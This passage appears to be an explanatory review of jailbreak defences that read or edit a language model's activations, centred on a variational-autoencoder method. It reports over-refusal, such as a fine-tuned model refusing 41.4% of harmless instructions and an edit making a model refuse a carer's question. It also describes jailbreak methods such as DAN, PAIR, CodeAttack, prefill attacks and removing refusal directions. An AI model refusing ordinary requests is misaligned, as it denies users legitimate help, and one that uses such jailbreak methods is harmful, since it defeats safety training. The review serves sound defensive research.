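# Refusing adversarial prompts with a variational autoencoder on a language model's activations, and how well such defences hold up

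## What the defence does and the background it needs

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses an input into a list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder rebuilds the input from the code. Recent work uses VAEs to defend large language models, the systems behind chatbots, against malicious prompts. The VAE's inputs are the vectors that the language model computes internally while it processes a prompt, and the defender trains the VAE so that certain entries of the code represent harmfulness, attack style or benignness. The defender can read those entries to detect a malicious prompt, and can also change them and put the decoded result back into the language model so that it refuses.

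Shu, Li and Li (2025), in *LatentGuard*, gave such a system the prompt "Describe the structure of an atom." Each layer of the language model produces vectors, and the defence copies the vectors from one layer. The encoder turns them into codes, and the edit raises the entry for benignness and lowers the entries for attacks. The decoder then turns the edited codes back into vectors, which replace the layer's own, and the remaining layers use them to produce the response. In this example, the model described protons, neutrons and electrons. Without the edit, it had continued the question with an invented demand for surgery without anaesthesia, and then refused that demand.

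The same method can also push the model towards refusal. Shu and colleagues give another prompt that asks, in the language of accident prevention, what commonly leads elderly people to fall down stairs, and requests detailed methods. The model answered it before the edit, but refused after an edit in the opposite direction, which raised the attack entries and lowered the benign entry. Shu and colleagues label this prompt adversarial, but anyone who took it for a sincere question from a carer would count the refusal as a mistake.

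### Activations, safety training and jailbreaks

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) describes a layer of a transformer, the standard design. An attention step lets each token's vector take in information from other tokens' vectors, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. Each step adds its output to its input. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer, and the activation space is the set of all possible activations.

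Even an old model like GPT-2 produces many activations. The version Zhang describes has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each vector, so a prompt of 20 tokens yields 240 activations of 768 numbers each. The model computes all of them in the single forward pass it needs anyway to start its answer. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) uses this fact in its definition of jailbreak detection, which requires the detector to compute one score for the prompt from the activations of one forward pass. The score should separate jailbreaks from benign prompts.

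Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, usually by having them imitate good responses and then rewarding outputs that people prefer. A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a safety-trained model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes jailbreaking as transforming a plainly harmful prompt into a new one. The change can be simple, such as adding an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's" or converting the whole request into Base64, an encoding that writes data as letters and digits. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) collects twelve families of attack, which also include suffixes found by automated search, translation into Zulu, requests split into parts, and persuasive rewording.

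A filter that looks only at the text can catch some of these attacks. An optimised suffix often looks like gibberish, so a language model assigns it a very low probability, which the filter can detect. Fluent attacks lack this sign. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who keep the malicious goal and vary only the framing, so that the text reads as normal prose. This is the main reason for looking inside the model. Tehabsim and colleagues write that internal signals "may retain information about malicious intent" after the attacker has rewritten the surface, and every defence of this type depends on that being true.

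Papers in this area use "latent space" for two different things. Writers on steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour, often mean the language model's activation space, while writers on VAEs mean the space of codes. In the stricter usage of Kingma and Welling's *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019), a latent variable is a part of a model that never appears in the data. By that definition only the code, z, is latent for the VAE, because the defender can copy the activation out of the language model and use it as the VAE's observed input, x. Calling z a "code", as Kingma and Welling did when they introduced the VAE in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), keeps the two spaces distinct.

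### How a variational autoencoder works

An ordinary autoencoder maps each input to one fixed code. The encoder of a VAE maps each input to a probability distribution over codes. In the usual design this is a bell curve for each dimension of the code, and the encoder outputs its mean μ and its standard deviation σ, whose square is the variance. (Many encoders output the logarithm of σ, which guarantees a positive σ.) The VAE then draws a code at random:

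z = μ + σ × ε

where ε is fresh noise from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The decoder takes z and produces its reconstruction of the input.

Writing the draw in this form lets the encoder be trained with gradients, which measure how a small change in each network weight would alter the objective. A random draw would normally block that calculation, but here all the randomness is in ε, which does not depend on the weights, so gradients can pass through μ and σ to the encoder. The noise also makes the decoder learn to rebuild the input from any code near μ, so nearby codes tend to decode to similar things. A defender who wants to edit codes needs this property, because an edited code is usually one that the encoder never produced.

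The training objective comes from probability theory. A VAE describes data as the outcome of two steps: a code comes from a fixed prior distribution p(z), normally the standard normal, and the decoder then gives a distribution p(x|z) over inputs. Ideally one would adjust the networks to make the real data as probable as possible, which means maximising log p(x). That requires a sum over every possible code, and for a neural decoder this sum has no exact formula and no efficient estimate. The encoder's distribution q(z|x) offers a way round. For any encoder,

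log p(x) = ELBO(x) + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here it measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the true distribution of codes for that input. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so the other term can never exceed log p(x). Statisticians call p(x) the evidence, so this other term is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Raising the ELBO makes the data more probable under the model, brings the encoder's distribution closer to the true one, or does both.

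The ELBO splits into two terms that are easy to interpret:

ELBO(x) = average of log p(x|z) − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The average is over codes drawn from the encoder. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance, this term is, up to constants, the negative squared distance between the input and its reconstruction, so it rewards accuracy. The other term penalises codes that stray from the prior. Sign conventions differ, which can mislead a newcomer. Zhang, for instance, describes minimising the ELBO, but the formula given there is the negative of the one above, so minimising it is the same as maximising the ELBO.

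When encoder and prior are both bell curves, the penalty needs no sampling. Kingma and Welling derive it in an appendix, and for one dimension of the code it comes to

penalty = ½ × ( μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ² )

Suppose the encoder outputs μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 for some activation. Then μ² is 4, σ² is 0.25, and −ln 0.25 is 1.386. The penalty is half of (4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or about 2.32 nats (3.3 bits). A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. The mean contributes 2 nats because it is two standard deviations from the centre of the prior, and the other 0.32 comes from the curve being narrower than the prior. If the encoder output μ = 0 and σ = 1, it would match the prior and the penalty would be zero.

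A large penalty means that the encoder gives this input a code far from the centre, or one much more exact than the prior, and so stores a lot of information specific to that input. A penalty of zero in every dimension is also a problem, because the encoder then outputs the same distribution for every input and the code carries no information. Training can get stuck in that state early on, when the decoder is still poor and the easiest way to improve the objective is to cut the penalty. A common remedy, which *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* describes, is to start the penalty's weight at zero and raise it slowly to one.

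Reconstruction error is the distance between an input and the version the decoder rebuilds from its code. The error may be large because the code is too small, or because the input is unlike anything in the training data and the networks never learned to represent it. In a defence on activations, the second cause could indicate an off-distribution activation, one unlike any that ordinary text produces in the model.

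Neither quantity measures harm. A blunt request for a poison recipe is fluent English, so the autoencoder may well reconstruct its activations accurately from an unremarkable code, while it may do badly on a harmless question in a rare dialect. The ELBO also has no term that makes any one dimension represent harmfulness, so the defender has to add labels to the training to get one, as Shu and colleagues do.

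### Detecting a prompt and editing a code

A detector turns the activations into a score and compares it with a threshold. The language model is unchanged, and the operator decides what an alarm triggers, such as a stock refusal or a closer check by a slower system. The established detector is the probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), much of the appeal of probes is that they need little extra computation, because they reuse what the model has already computed and avoid running another language model over the text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) finds simple linear probes strong enough to be candidates for the first stage of a layered defence. A VAE used for detection does the same job as a probe but computes the code as an intermediate step, and this added complexity needs to be justified.

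To edit an activation, the defender changes entries of its latent code, decodes the result, and substitutes it for the original activation. The model then produces the refusal in its own words. Unlike detection, editing feeds some reconstruction error into all the later layers, even when the edit is tiny, because the decoder's output is never a perfect copy. The defence also has to choose which way to push each prompt, since pushing every prompt towards refusal would make the model refuse harmless ones too. It therefore has to sort the prompts first, which is a detection problem.

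### What an attacker knows

How well a defence holds up depends on who attacks it. Researchers working on image classifiers settled on a useful way to classify attackers years ago. Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) describes a zero-knowledge adversary, usually called an oblivious attacker, who designs the attack against the unprotected model and does not know that a detector is there. This attacker may still know everything about the underlying model. A test on a fixed collection of published jailbreak prompts represents an oblivious attacker, since nobody wrote those prompts with the new defence in mind.

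An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. What the attacker can do depends on their access to the system. With query access only, they can send prompts and observe the responses, as any chatbot customer can. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this a black-box attack and considers it the most practical kind. It is weaker than an attack with full access, but the attacker can still send many variants of a request, see which ones the system refuses, and build on the rest. Some of the attack families in Tehabsim and colleagues' collection automate this by using a second language model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly.

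An attacker with full (white-box) access has the weights of both the language model and the VAE. They can calculate how each change to the prompt would affect the detector's score and the model's answer, and search for a prompt that defeats the detector and the model together. Few real attackers have this much access, but according to NIST, testing with it measures how a system performs in the worst case. An attacker with partial access may know the design of the defence and how the defender trained it, but not have the trained copy. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review of work on images, describes this attacker as building an estimate of the detector and attacking that.

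### How to measure success

The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model refuses. It should be high on harmful prompts and near zero on harmless ones, where it measures over-refusal. A model that refuses everything scores 100% on both, so a refusal rate is meaningless without the type of prompt.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under attack. It can be lower than 100% minus the refusal rate, because a model whose activations an edit has scrambled may produce nonsense, which is neither a refusal nor a success for the attacker. The judge of which answers count as harmful may be a person, another language model or a crude search for set phrases. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of these rates fail, either because the judge is unreliable or because the two rates measure different things. For example,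 the two rates may be based on different numbers of attempts per request. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, independently of the others, an attacker who makes one attempt has a success rate of 10%, while one who makes twenty and keeps the best result reaches about 88% against the same model.

Detectors need different measures, because they output a score and their errors depend on the threshold. The defender scores a set of harmless prompts and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, the false positive rate, scores above it. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a rate of 1%, ten may score above the threshold. Recall at a fixed false positive rate is the share of harmful prompts that the detector catches at that threshold. The rate holds only for harmless prompts like those used to set the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector's threshold for a 5% false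 positive rate on a curated set of instructions, and the detector flagged 23.6% of benign prompts from real chatbot users.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector without setting a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Papers report it widely, but it can be high even when a detector misses many attacks. Suppose that 60 of 100 attacks score above every harmless prompt, while the other 40 score above 90% of the harmless prompts and below the rest. The AUROC is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. At a false positive rate of 5%, the threshold is higher than the scores of those 40 attacks, so the detector misses them all. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a similar result for a real monitor, which had an AUROC of 0.957 on one test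 set and caught 64% of the positive cases at a 5% budget.

Even a 5% false-positive rate is high for a public service. Suppose a million prompts arrive in a day and one in a thousand is an attack. A detector that catches about 64% of attacks at that false-positive rate would catch about 640 of the 1,000 attacks and flag nearly 50,000 harmless prompts, so only about one flagged prompt in eighty would be an attack. This is why *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares its detectors at a refusal rate of 0.1% on real users' conversations.

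## Checking where harmful meaning lies in the model's activations

Before training a VAE, a defender can check whether harmful intent really does stay visible in the language model's activations when an attacker disguises the prompt. This assumption breaks down into five premises:

- The activations carry information about harmfulness before the model produces its first word.
- Harmful prompts share a direction or a compact region in activation space.
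- Jailbreaks leave this signal in place.
- A classifier can tell the signal apart from topic and writing style.
- Changing the signal changes whether the model refuses.

A detector only reads activations, so it could work even if changing them had no effect on refusal. A defence that edits activations needs all five premises to hold. Researchers have good evidence that harmfulness can be read from activations when a request is stated plainly. They have weaker evidence that it can still be read when the request is disguised, or that altering this signal produces refusals only where a defender wants them.

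### Harmfulness before the first word of the answer

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, trained probes on seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. At every layer, they trained a small two-layer network to separate harmful prompts from benign ones using the activation of the prompt's last token, which can draw on the whole prompt through attention. The best probes reached 99% accuracy before the model had produced any output. The signal was often present even in prompts that the model then answered, a mismatch they call the recognition–enforcement gap. They attribute this gap to later layers weakening or overriding a safety signal from the middle layers, because training has also given the model a strong tendency to follow instructions. Their detector, which combines probes from several layers,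 missed half as many harmful prompts as the model's own refusals did.

High probe accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but the later layers may never use it. Liu and colleagues accept this and treat separability only as a diagnostic signal.

Researchers can also ask the model whether a prompt is harmful. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) had three chat models with 4 to 14 billion parameters classify prompts as safe or unsafe. The models correctly classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections of harmful requests, and at least 99.8% of ordinary instructions. They can therefore recognise harmful requests that are plainly worded, although asking them explicitly may trigger a computation they would not otherwise run.

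The result also depends on which token the defender reads. Chat software wraps the user's text in a template, so a few fixed tokens follow the instruction. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last token of the instruction with the last token of the whole prompt. They built one reference cluster from harmful instructions that the model refused and another from harmless instructions that it answered. They then checked where the model's mistakes fell relative to these clusters, counting as mistakes the harmful instructions it answered and the harmless ones it refused. At the last token of the instruction, the mistakes grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful instruction lay near other harmful instructions even when the model answered it. At the last token of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model was about to answer or refuse.

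These were plain instructions without any jailbreak. Their forum post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* adds that only the last instruction token showed the grouping by harmfulness, among the neighbouring tokens they examined. Many studies read the activations at the last token of the whole prompt instead. A defender who does the same may end up predicting whether the model will refuse, and for a successful jailbreak the prediction would be that it won't.

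### Directions for refusal and for harmfulness

The simplest way to look for a shared signal is to subtract two averages:

direction = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

Researchers usually scale the result to length 1 and call it r. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues argued that a single direction of this kind determines whether a chat model refuses. They tested it in two ways. Adding a multiple of r to the activations of harmless prompts made the model refuse them. Removing r made the model answer harmful ones. To remove a direction from an activation x, one subtracts the part of x that lies along it:

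x′ = x − (r · x) r

If r is (1, 0) and x is (3, 4), then r · x is 3 and x′ is (0, 4), which is x without its component along r.

More than one direction in a model's activations can control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for directions that caused refusals when added, and that stopped refusals when removed without changing answers to harmless prompts. They then extended the search to cones. A cone consists of every combination of a few perpendicular basis directions with weights of zero or more, so a cone with two basis directions is the quarter-plane between them. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions controlled refusal. When they sampled 256 directions from each cone, the weakest ones controlled refusal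 less well as the number of dimensions rose, and this happened sooner in small models.

Perpendicular directions can also interfere with each other. Removing one leaves the other unchanged at that layer, as the formula above implies, but later layers are non-linear and can mix the two. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this on 128 harmful instructions and found that removing one refusal direction weakened a perpendicular one in later layers. They then found several directions that do not affect each other at any layer. On Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together disabled refusal more often than removing the averaged direction did. An attacker can weaken such a direction through text alone, since optimised suffixes that did so jailbroke the model 36% of the time. For a VAE, a single code entry for refusal could therefore miss part of the mechanism, and two entries that look independent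 in the code may interact once the language model processes the decoded activation.

According to *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the direction for harmfulness seems to vary more between categories of risk than the direction for refusal does. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo 1*, an exploratory study of an open model, likewise found that subcategories of harm occupy a shared, structured space but do not converge on one direction.

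The two concepts also have different directions in the model's activations. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In their conference slides, Zhao and colleagues report a similarity of about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2. Moving an activation ten units along one direction therefore moves it only about one unit along the other.

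In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured this relationship across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. To isolate refusal, they switched off the attention heads most responsible for it and compared the activations before and after. The difference on a harmful prompt contains refusal plus any side effects of switching off the heads, so they subtracted the difference on a benign prompt, which contains only the side effects. The similarity between the two axes was about −0.9 in early layers, but in deep layers it was roughly the same as between random pairs of vectors.

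*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead used averages from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions agreed most closely around layer 12 of 32, and little in late layers. The two studies' results differ for the earlier layers, possibly because they extracted the directions differently, but match for the late ones. A defender who trains a code entry on harmfulness labels in a late layer may therefore get an entry with little connection to refusal.

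### Regions, and what a plot can show

In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) looked for a region instead of a direction. They collected 32,507 benign, harmful and jailbreak prompts, with the jailbreaks made using seven attack methods, and plotted the last-token activations of Vicuna-7B, an older open chat model. The harmful prompts formed a cluster, but less than 40% of jailbreak activations fell within it at every layer.

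Gao and colleagues tested whether this cluster had an edge by pushing the activations of harmful prompts in random directions. Without a push, the model's defence success rate was above 99%. At the earliest layer, the rate fell sharply when the push was between 10 and 20 units long. At deeper layers, it fell only with longer pushes. They interpret the sharp fall as a "safety boundary" around harmful activations. However, a long random push also creates an off-distribution activation, which later layers may process badly for reasons unrelated to harm. Pushing harmless prompts by the same distances would help distinguish the two explanations.

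Much of the evidence about regions comes from plots in two or three dimensions, while an activation of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096. Overlap in such a plot is weak evidence of overlap in the full space. The usual method, principal component analysis (PCA), plots the directions along which the points spread out most, and these may not be the directions that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose that harmful prompts average +1 on one coordinate and harmless prompts −1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group, while two other coordinates have a standard deviation of 10 and are unrelated to harm. A threshold at zero on the first coordinate would separate the groups almost perfectly, but a two-dimensional PCA plot would show the other two coordinates, and the groups would overlap.

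Good separation of the prompts used to fit the boundary can also mislead, so only accuracy on new prompts is informative. In a space of d dimensions, a flat boundary can divide d + 1 points into any two groups, unless the points all lie in a flat subspace of fewer dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and 200 prompts, a boundary would exist even if the labels were random.

The number of prompts can also change where jailbreaks appear in a projection. When Gao and colleagues repeated an earlier analysis with 100 prompts of each type, a straight line separated harmful from benign prompts, and most jailbreaks fell on the benign side. With 5,000 harmful and 5,000 benign prompts, half of the jailbreaks fell among the harmful prompts, and no straight line separated harmful from benign. In another layer, jailbreaks lay beside benign prompts in a sample of 60 per type, but apart from both other groups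 in a sample of 500. Gao and colleagues conclude that harmful and benign activations are not linearly separable in most layers, but a projection cannot establish this. On Gemma-3-4b, for instance, Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier that reached 99% on test prompts from the same collections as its training prompts.

More recent plots suggest that jailbreaks do not form one group. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) projected Llama-3.1-8B's activations for seven families of jailbreak and four sets of benign prompts into three dimensions. The families occupied different regions, and some overlapped with benign prompts, including harmless questions that contain alarming words. Dang and colleagues note that the plots cannot show whether a shared safety direction exists in the full activation space, and the defence they built does not need one.

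Some detectors can handle malicious prompts whose activations lie in several regions. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) finds the stored activations nearest to a new prompt's and scores the prompt by the share of them that are malicious. This works however many clusters the malicious examples form, provided that the new prompt lies near one of them. The threshold did not carry over well between models. On a model that Azov and colleagues had not used to choose their settings, recalibrating only the threshold raised the F1 score on text, which combines precision and recall, from 0.62 to 0.79. An attack family in a region with no stored examples would still be a problem for both this detector and a VAE.

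### How disguises change the signal

Chua and colleagues measured harmfulness and refusal separately for three kinds of successful jailbreak. DAN prompts tell the model to play a character without rules. PAIR uses a second language model to reword the request until it works. CodeAttack hides the request in a programming task. The table gives the results at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, first while the model reads the prompt and then during its response, at the token where the signals peak for that kind of prompt.

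| Prompt | Harmfulness, reading the prompt | Refusal, reading the prompt | Both signals during the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active | Strong |
| DAN | Active | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Active | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |
| Benign request | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

Of these three attacks, only DAN fits the recognition–enforcement gap while the model is reading the prompt. CodeAttack prompts lie close to benign ones on both measures, so a detector using these two directions would probably miss them. With PAIR, the refusal direction was active but the model answered anyway, which is further evidence that refusal does not depend on one direction alone.

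Zhao and colleagues also found mixed results. In their tests, jailbreaks generally suppressed the refusal signal, while the harmfulness signal stayed large for only some of them. They used the harmfulness signal to build a detector called Latent Guard, which is unrelated to Shu and colleagues' LatentGuard. It correctly classified 75% of persuasive rewordings that had jailbroken Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate language model trained to moderate content.

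A stricter test compares harmful and harmless prompts under the same jailbreak. In *Align in Depth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite harmful AdvBench requests into harmless ones, keeping as much of the original wording as possible, and checked the results with a safety classifier. They then applied each of two jailbreaks, CodeAttack and DRA, to both versions. DRA disguises a request and has the model reconstruct it. They trained linear probes on Llama-3-8B's activations for 10% of the prompts and tested them on the other 90%.

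The probes were almost perfect on the undisguised pairs. On the disguised pairs, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points to around 80%, and the error rate rose tenfold. Random guessing would give 50%, so some of the signal remains, but a detector that is wrong about one prompt in five is of little use as a filter. Harmful and harmless prompts were nearly indistinguishable in the PCA projection even though the probes still classified four in five correctly, so prompts that overlap in a plot may still be separable.

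Studies disagree about whether a defender can catch the signal in the response when it is weak in the prompt. Chua and colleagues found that harmfulness becomes visible again as the model writes its answer. Zhang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless responses become harder to separate as a harmful response gets longer. Zhang and colleagues took their harmless responses from prompts with the same jailbreak applied, whereas Chua and colleagues compared jailbreaks with answers to ordinary harmless prompts. Part of the signal Chua and colleagues found could therefore come from the unusual format of a jailbroken answer. The methods also differ in other ways. For example, one study used a new probe for each token, while the other used one direction averaged over the first 32 tokens. The cause of the disagreement therefore remains uncertain.

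### Telling harm from topic and style

A probe can score well without detecting harm, because harmful test prompts often come from one collection and harmless ones from another, and the collections differ in subject, length and phrasing. Wang and colleagues studied this in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless collection, using at most 500 prompts from each. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but they detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, which were not used in training.

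A much simpler classifier, which counted words and short phrases and didn't use the language model, did nearly as well on the familiar collections. It scored between 84% and 100%, with most results above 95%. If word counts can separate two test sets, a good score on them is not evidence that the activations contain anything beyond differences in wording.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of prompts but kept the sentence structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. Probes trained on the original prompts correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these new versions as harmless. When the structure was changed too, accuracy rose again to between 83% and 100%. The probes had apparently learned phrasing typical of harmful test sets. They also reacted to single words, raising false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a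 Python process.

The probes may have labelled the reworded harmless prompts correctly because they labelled most unfamiliar prompts as benign, including harmful ones from AdvBench and HarmBench. That tendency would produce the same result whatever the probes had learned about phrasing. It is harder to see how it would cause the false alarms on the bread-type questions.

It is unclear whether the shortcut comes from the activations or from how the probe is trained. The same models classified AdvBench and HarmBench almost perfectly when asked, so they can evidently compute harmfulness from the text. Wang and colleagues found the problem in early, middle and late layers and with several types of classifier. Their standard set-up reads the last token, however, and Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that reading the last token of the instruction instead could work better. More varied training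 data might also help, since a probe trained on a single harmful collection can rely on that collection's quirks.

A VAE has the same weakness. If the harmful examples in its training data all share a style, the entry labelled harmfulness can encode that style and still fit every label. *Turning the VAE into a detector* covers attempts to separate a prompt's goal from its framing. But if a carer and an attacker ask the question about elderly people falling down stairs in exactly the same words, the activations are identical, and no detector that sees only the prompt can tell the two people apart.

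### Whether changing the signal changes refusal

Zhao and colleagues tested their harmfulness and refusal directions by giving the model an instruction, such as one to make a cake, and asking whether following it could cause harm. The model was told to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise, so the correct answer for a harmless instruction resembled a refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Without the extra question, either direction could make the model refuse a harmless request. The harmfulness direction thus changes how the model classifies the request, while the refusal direction mainly makes it produce words of refusal.

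A reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The researchers agreed that their refusal direction may act shallowly, by eliciting refusal tokens. This matters because counting phrases such as "Sorry" can't show whether an edit changed how the model treats a request or only the opening words of its response.

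Adding the harmfulness direction to a model's activations worked poorly as a defence in at least one test. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studies the prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. It tested adding the direction throughout the response of Qwen2.5-1.5B, at many layers and strengths. The best settings restored refusal on 71% to 83% of the harmful prompts, but the model also refused 40% to 50% of the benign ones. Weaker settings made over-refusal worse, and stronger ones destroyed the output. A monitor that read the same representation without changing it flagged every harmful prompt under attack, with no false positives.

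The same representation worked well for detection but badly for editing, though this result comes from one small model and one attack. Applying the edit only to prompts that the detector flags would leave most benign prompts unchanged, but a stock refusal might then work just as well.

The effect also varies between models. Wu and colleagues pushed activations towards harmfulness on 100 prompts that have both an innocent and a malicious reading. After the push, Llama-3.1-8B treated 42% of the prompts as malicious, Mistral-7B 74% and Qwen2.5-7B 96%. When they treated a prompt as malicious, Mistral and Qwen refused more than 93% of the time. Llama refused only 9.5% of the time and otherwise wrote harmful content with a warning attached. On Llama, raising the harmfulness signal without also raising refusal could therefore make the output worse.

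Other interventions do restore refusals. Gao and colleagues, for example, pull unusually high or low coordinates of an activation back towards the layer's average. They report an average defence success rate above 98% on AdvBench jailbreaks, while general ability falls by less than 2%. Their method treats all outlying coordinates alike and uses no representation of harm, so its success suggests that jailbreaks produce abnormal activations, but doesn't suggest that a harmfulness signal controls refusal.

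Chua and colleagues instead retrain the model so that harmfulness and refusal rise together. For each harmful prompt, the training adds the penalty

max(0, m − harmfulness) + max(0, m − refusal)

where each signal is the cosine similarity between the activation and the relevant direction, and m is a chosen margin. The penalty disappears only when both signals reach the margin. For harmless prompts, another penalty keeps both signals at or below zero. The average attack success rate over four jailbreaks fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen2.5-7B. The training also included written refusals for the model to imitate, so these figures alone do not show how much the link between the two signals contributed.

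### Checks to run before training a VAE

A defender can test the premises on a particular model with stored activations, a linear probe and a way to add a vector during the forward pass, which takes much less work than building the full defence. Comparing activations at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the prompt, at several layers, is useful because results in the studies above differ by position.

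The test set should contain whole attack families that were absent from the probe's training data. A random split puts variants of the same template on both sides, so the probe can succeed just by recognising the template. With the twelve families in Tehabsim and colleagues' collection, one could train on eleven, test on the twelfth, and repeat this for each family. Results should be reported for each family, because a detector that catches 95% of the attacks in eleven families and none in the twelfth still averages 87%. Whole collections of plain harmful requests should be held out too, because Wang and colleagues' probes failed on new collections even without any jailbreak.

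Showing that a probe rarely raises false alarms takes a large sample of harmless prompts. If it raises none on 100 harmless prompts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). To support a rate below 0.1%, a defender needs about 3,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

To match topics across the two classes, the defender can follow Zhang and colleagues by rewriting each harmful request into a harmless one with nearly the same words, checking the result, and applying the same disguise to both. Both versions should go into the same part of the data split, so that the probe cannot use what it learned about one to classify the other. A word-counting classifier trained on the same data gives a baseline. If the probe does no better, the defender has no evidence yet that the activations provide any information beyond the text.

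The causal test adds the candidate direction to the activations and measures refusals on harmful and harmless prompts separately. A random vector of the same length serves as a control, because any large enough change to the activations may disturb the model. A person or a tested judge should read a sample of the responses and count nonsense separately from refusals. If refusals rise as much on harmless prompts as on harmful ones, the direction may still be good enough for a detector, but the defender has a reason not to edit the activations with it.

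## Training the VAE on activations

LatentGuard starts by fine-tuning a language model to explain why it refuses or accepts a request, then trains a VAE on the fine-tuned model's activations. Shu and colleagues did this for two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. They did not release their code or trained models, citing possible misuse, so anyone repeating the work must rely on the written description, which does not specify several important choices.

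### Fine-tuning on explained refusals

The harmful training prompts came from SorryBench, a collection of requests that a safe model should refuse. Shu and colleagues added versions disguised with published jailbreaks, including DRA and persuasive rewording (PAP). The harmless prompts came from a public collection of about 10,000 instructions. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the responses for the model to imitate. In the published examples, a response gives a verdict, then discusses the user's purpose, the risks and the safety policy, and ends with an answer or a refusal.

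The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The training loss fell from 2.1 to 0.9 on Qwen and from 2.5 to 0.5 on Mistral.

The recipe follows *Safety is Not Only About Refusal* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which models learned from reasoning they had generated themselves. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) combined a standard refusal with reasoning from either the model itself or GPT-4. LatentGuard's training responses also contain both reasoning and a refusal, and including the refusal may do some harm. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that models trained on the reasoning alone refused fewer harmless prompts than models whose training responses also stated a refusal.

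Fine-tuning alone raised Qwen's refusals of plain AdvBench requests from 3.9% to 98.4%. It also raised refusals of harmless instructions from 0% to 41.4%, while on Mistral these rose only from 0.7% to 10.9%. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that two other safety-training methods raised a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's over-refusal from 1.6% to 41.2% and 36.4% on XSTest, whose harmless prompts deliberately resemble dangerous ones. LatentGuard's harmless prompts are everyday instructions, so its 41.4% on Qwen is worse than the comparison suggests.

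The starting figure of 3.9% is also odd, since Gao and colleagues found that even Vicuna-7B, an older model, resisted over 99% of plain harmful prompts. The prompt format may be the cause. The published example responses begin with a turn marker that neither model's chat template uses. A model given an unfamiliar template may continue the user's message instead of answering it, as happened with the question about the atom. If this was common, part of the over-refusal came from formatting, and the VAE learned from activations that would not occur in normal use.

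### The code and its labels

Activations in both models have 4,096 numbers. The VAE compresses each one into a code of 2,052, about half as many. Of these entries, 52 have labels:

| Labelled entries | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harm category | 30 | Violence, terrorism |
| Attack strategy | 21 | DRA, PAP, none |
| Benign flag | 1 | Yes or no |

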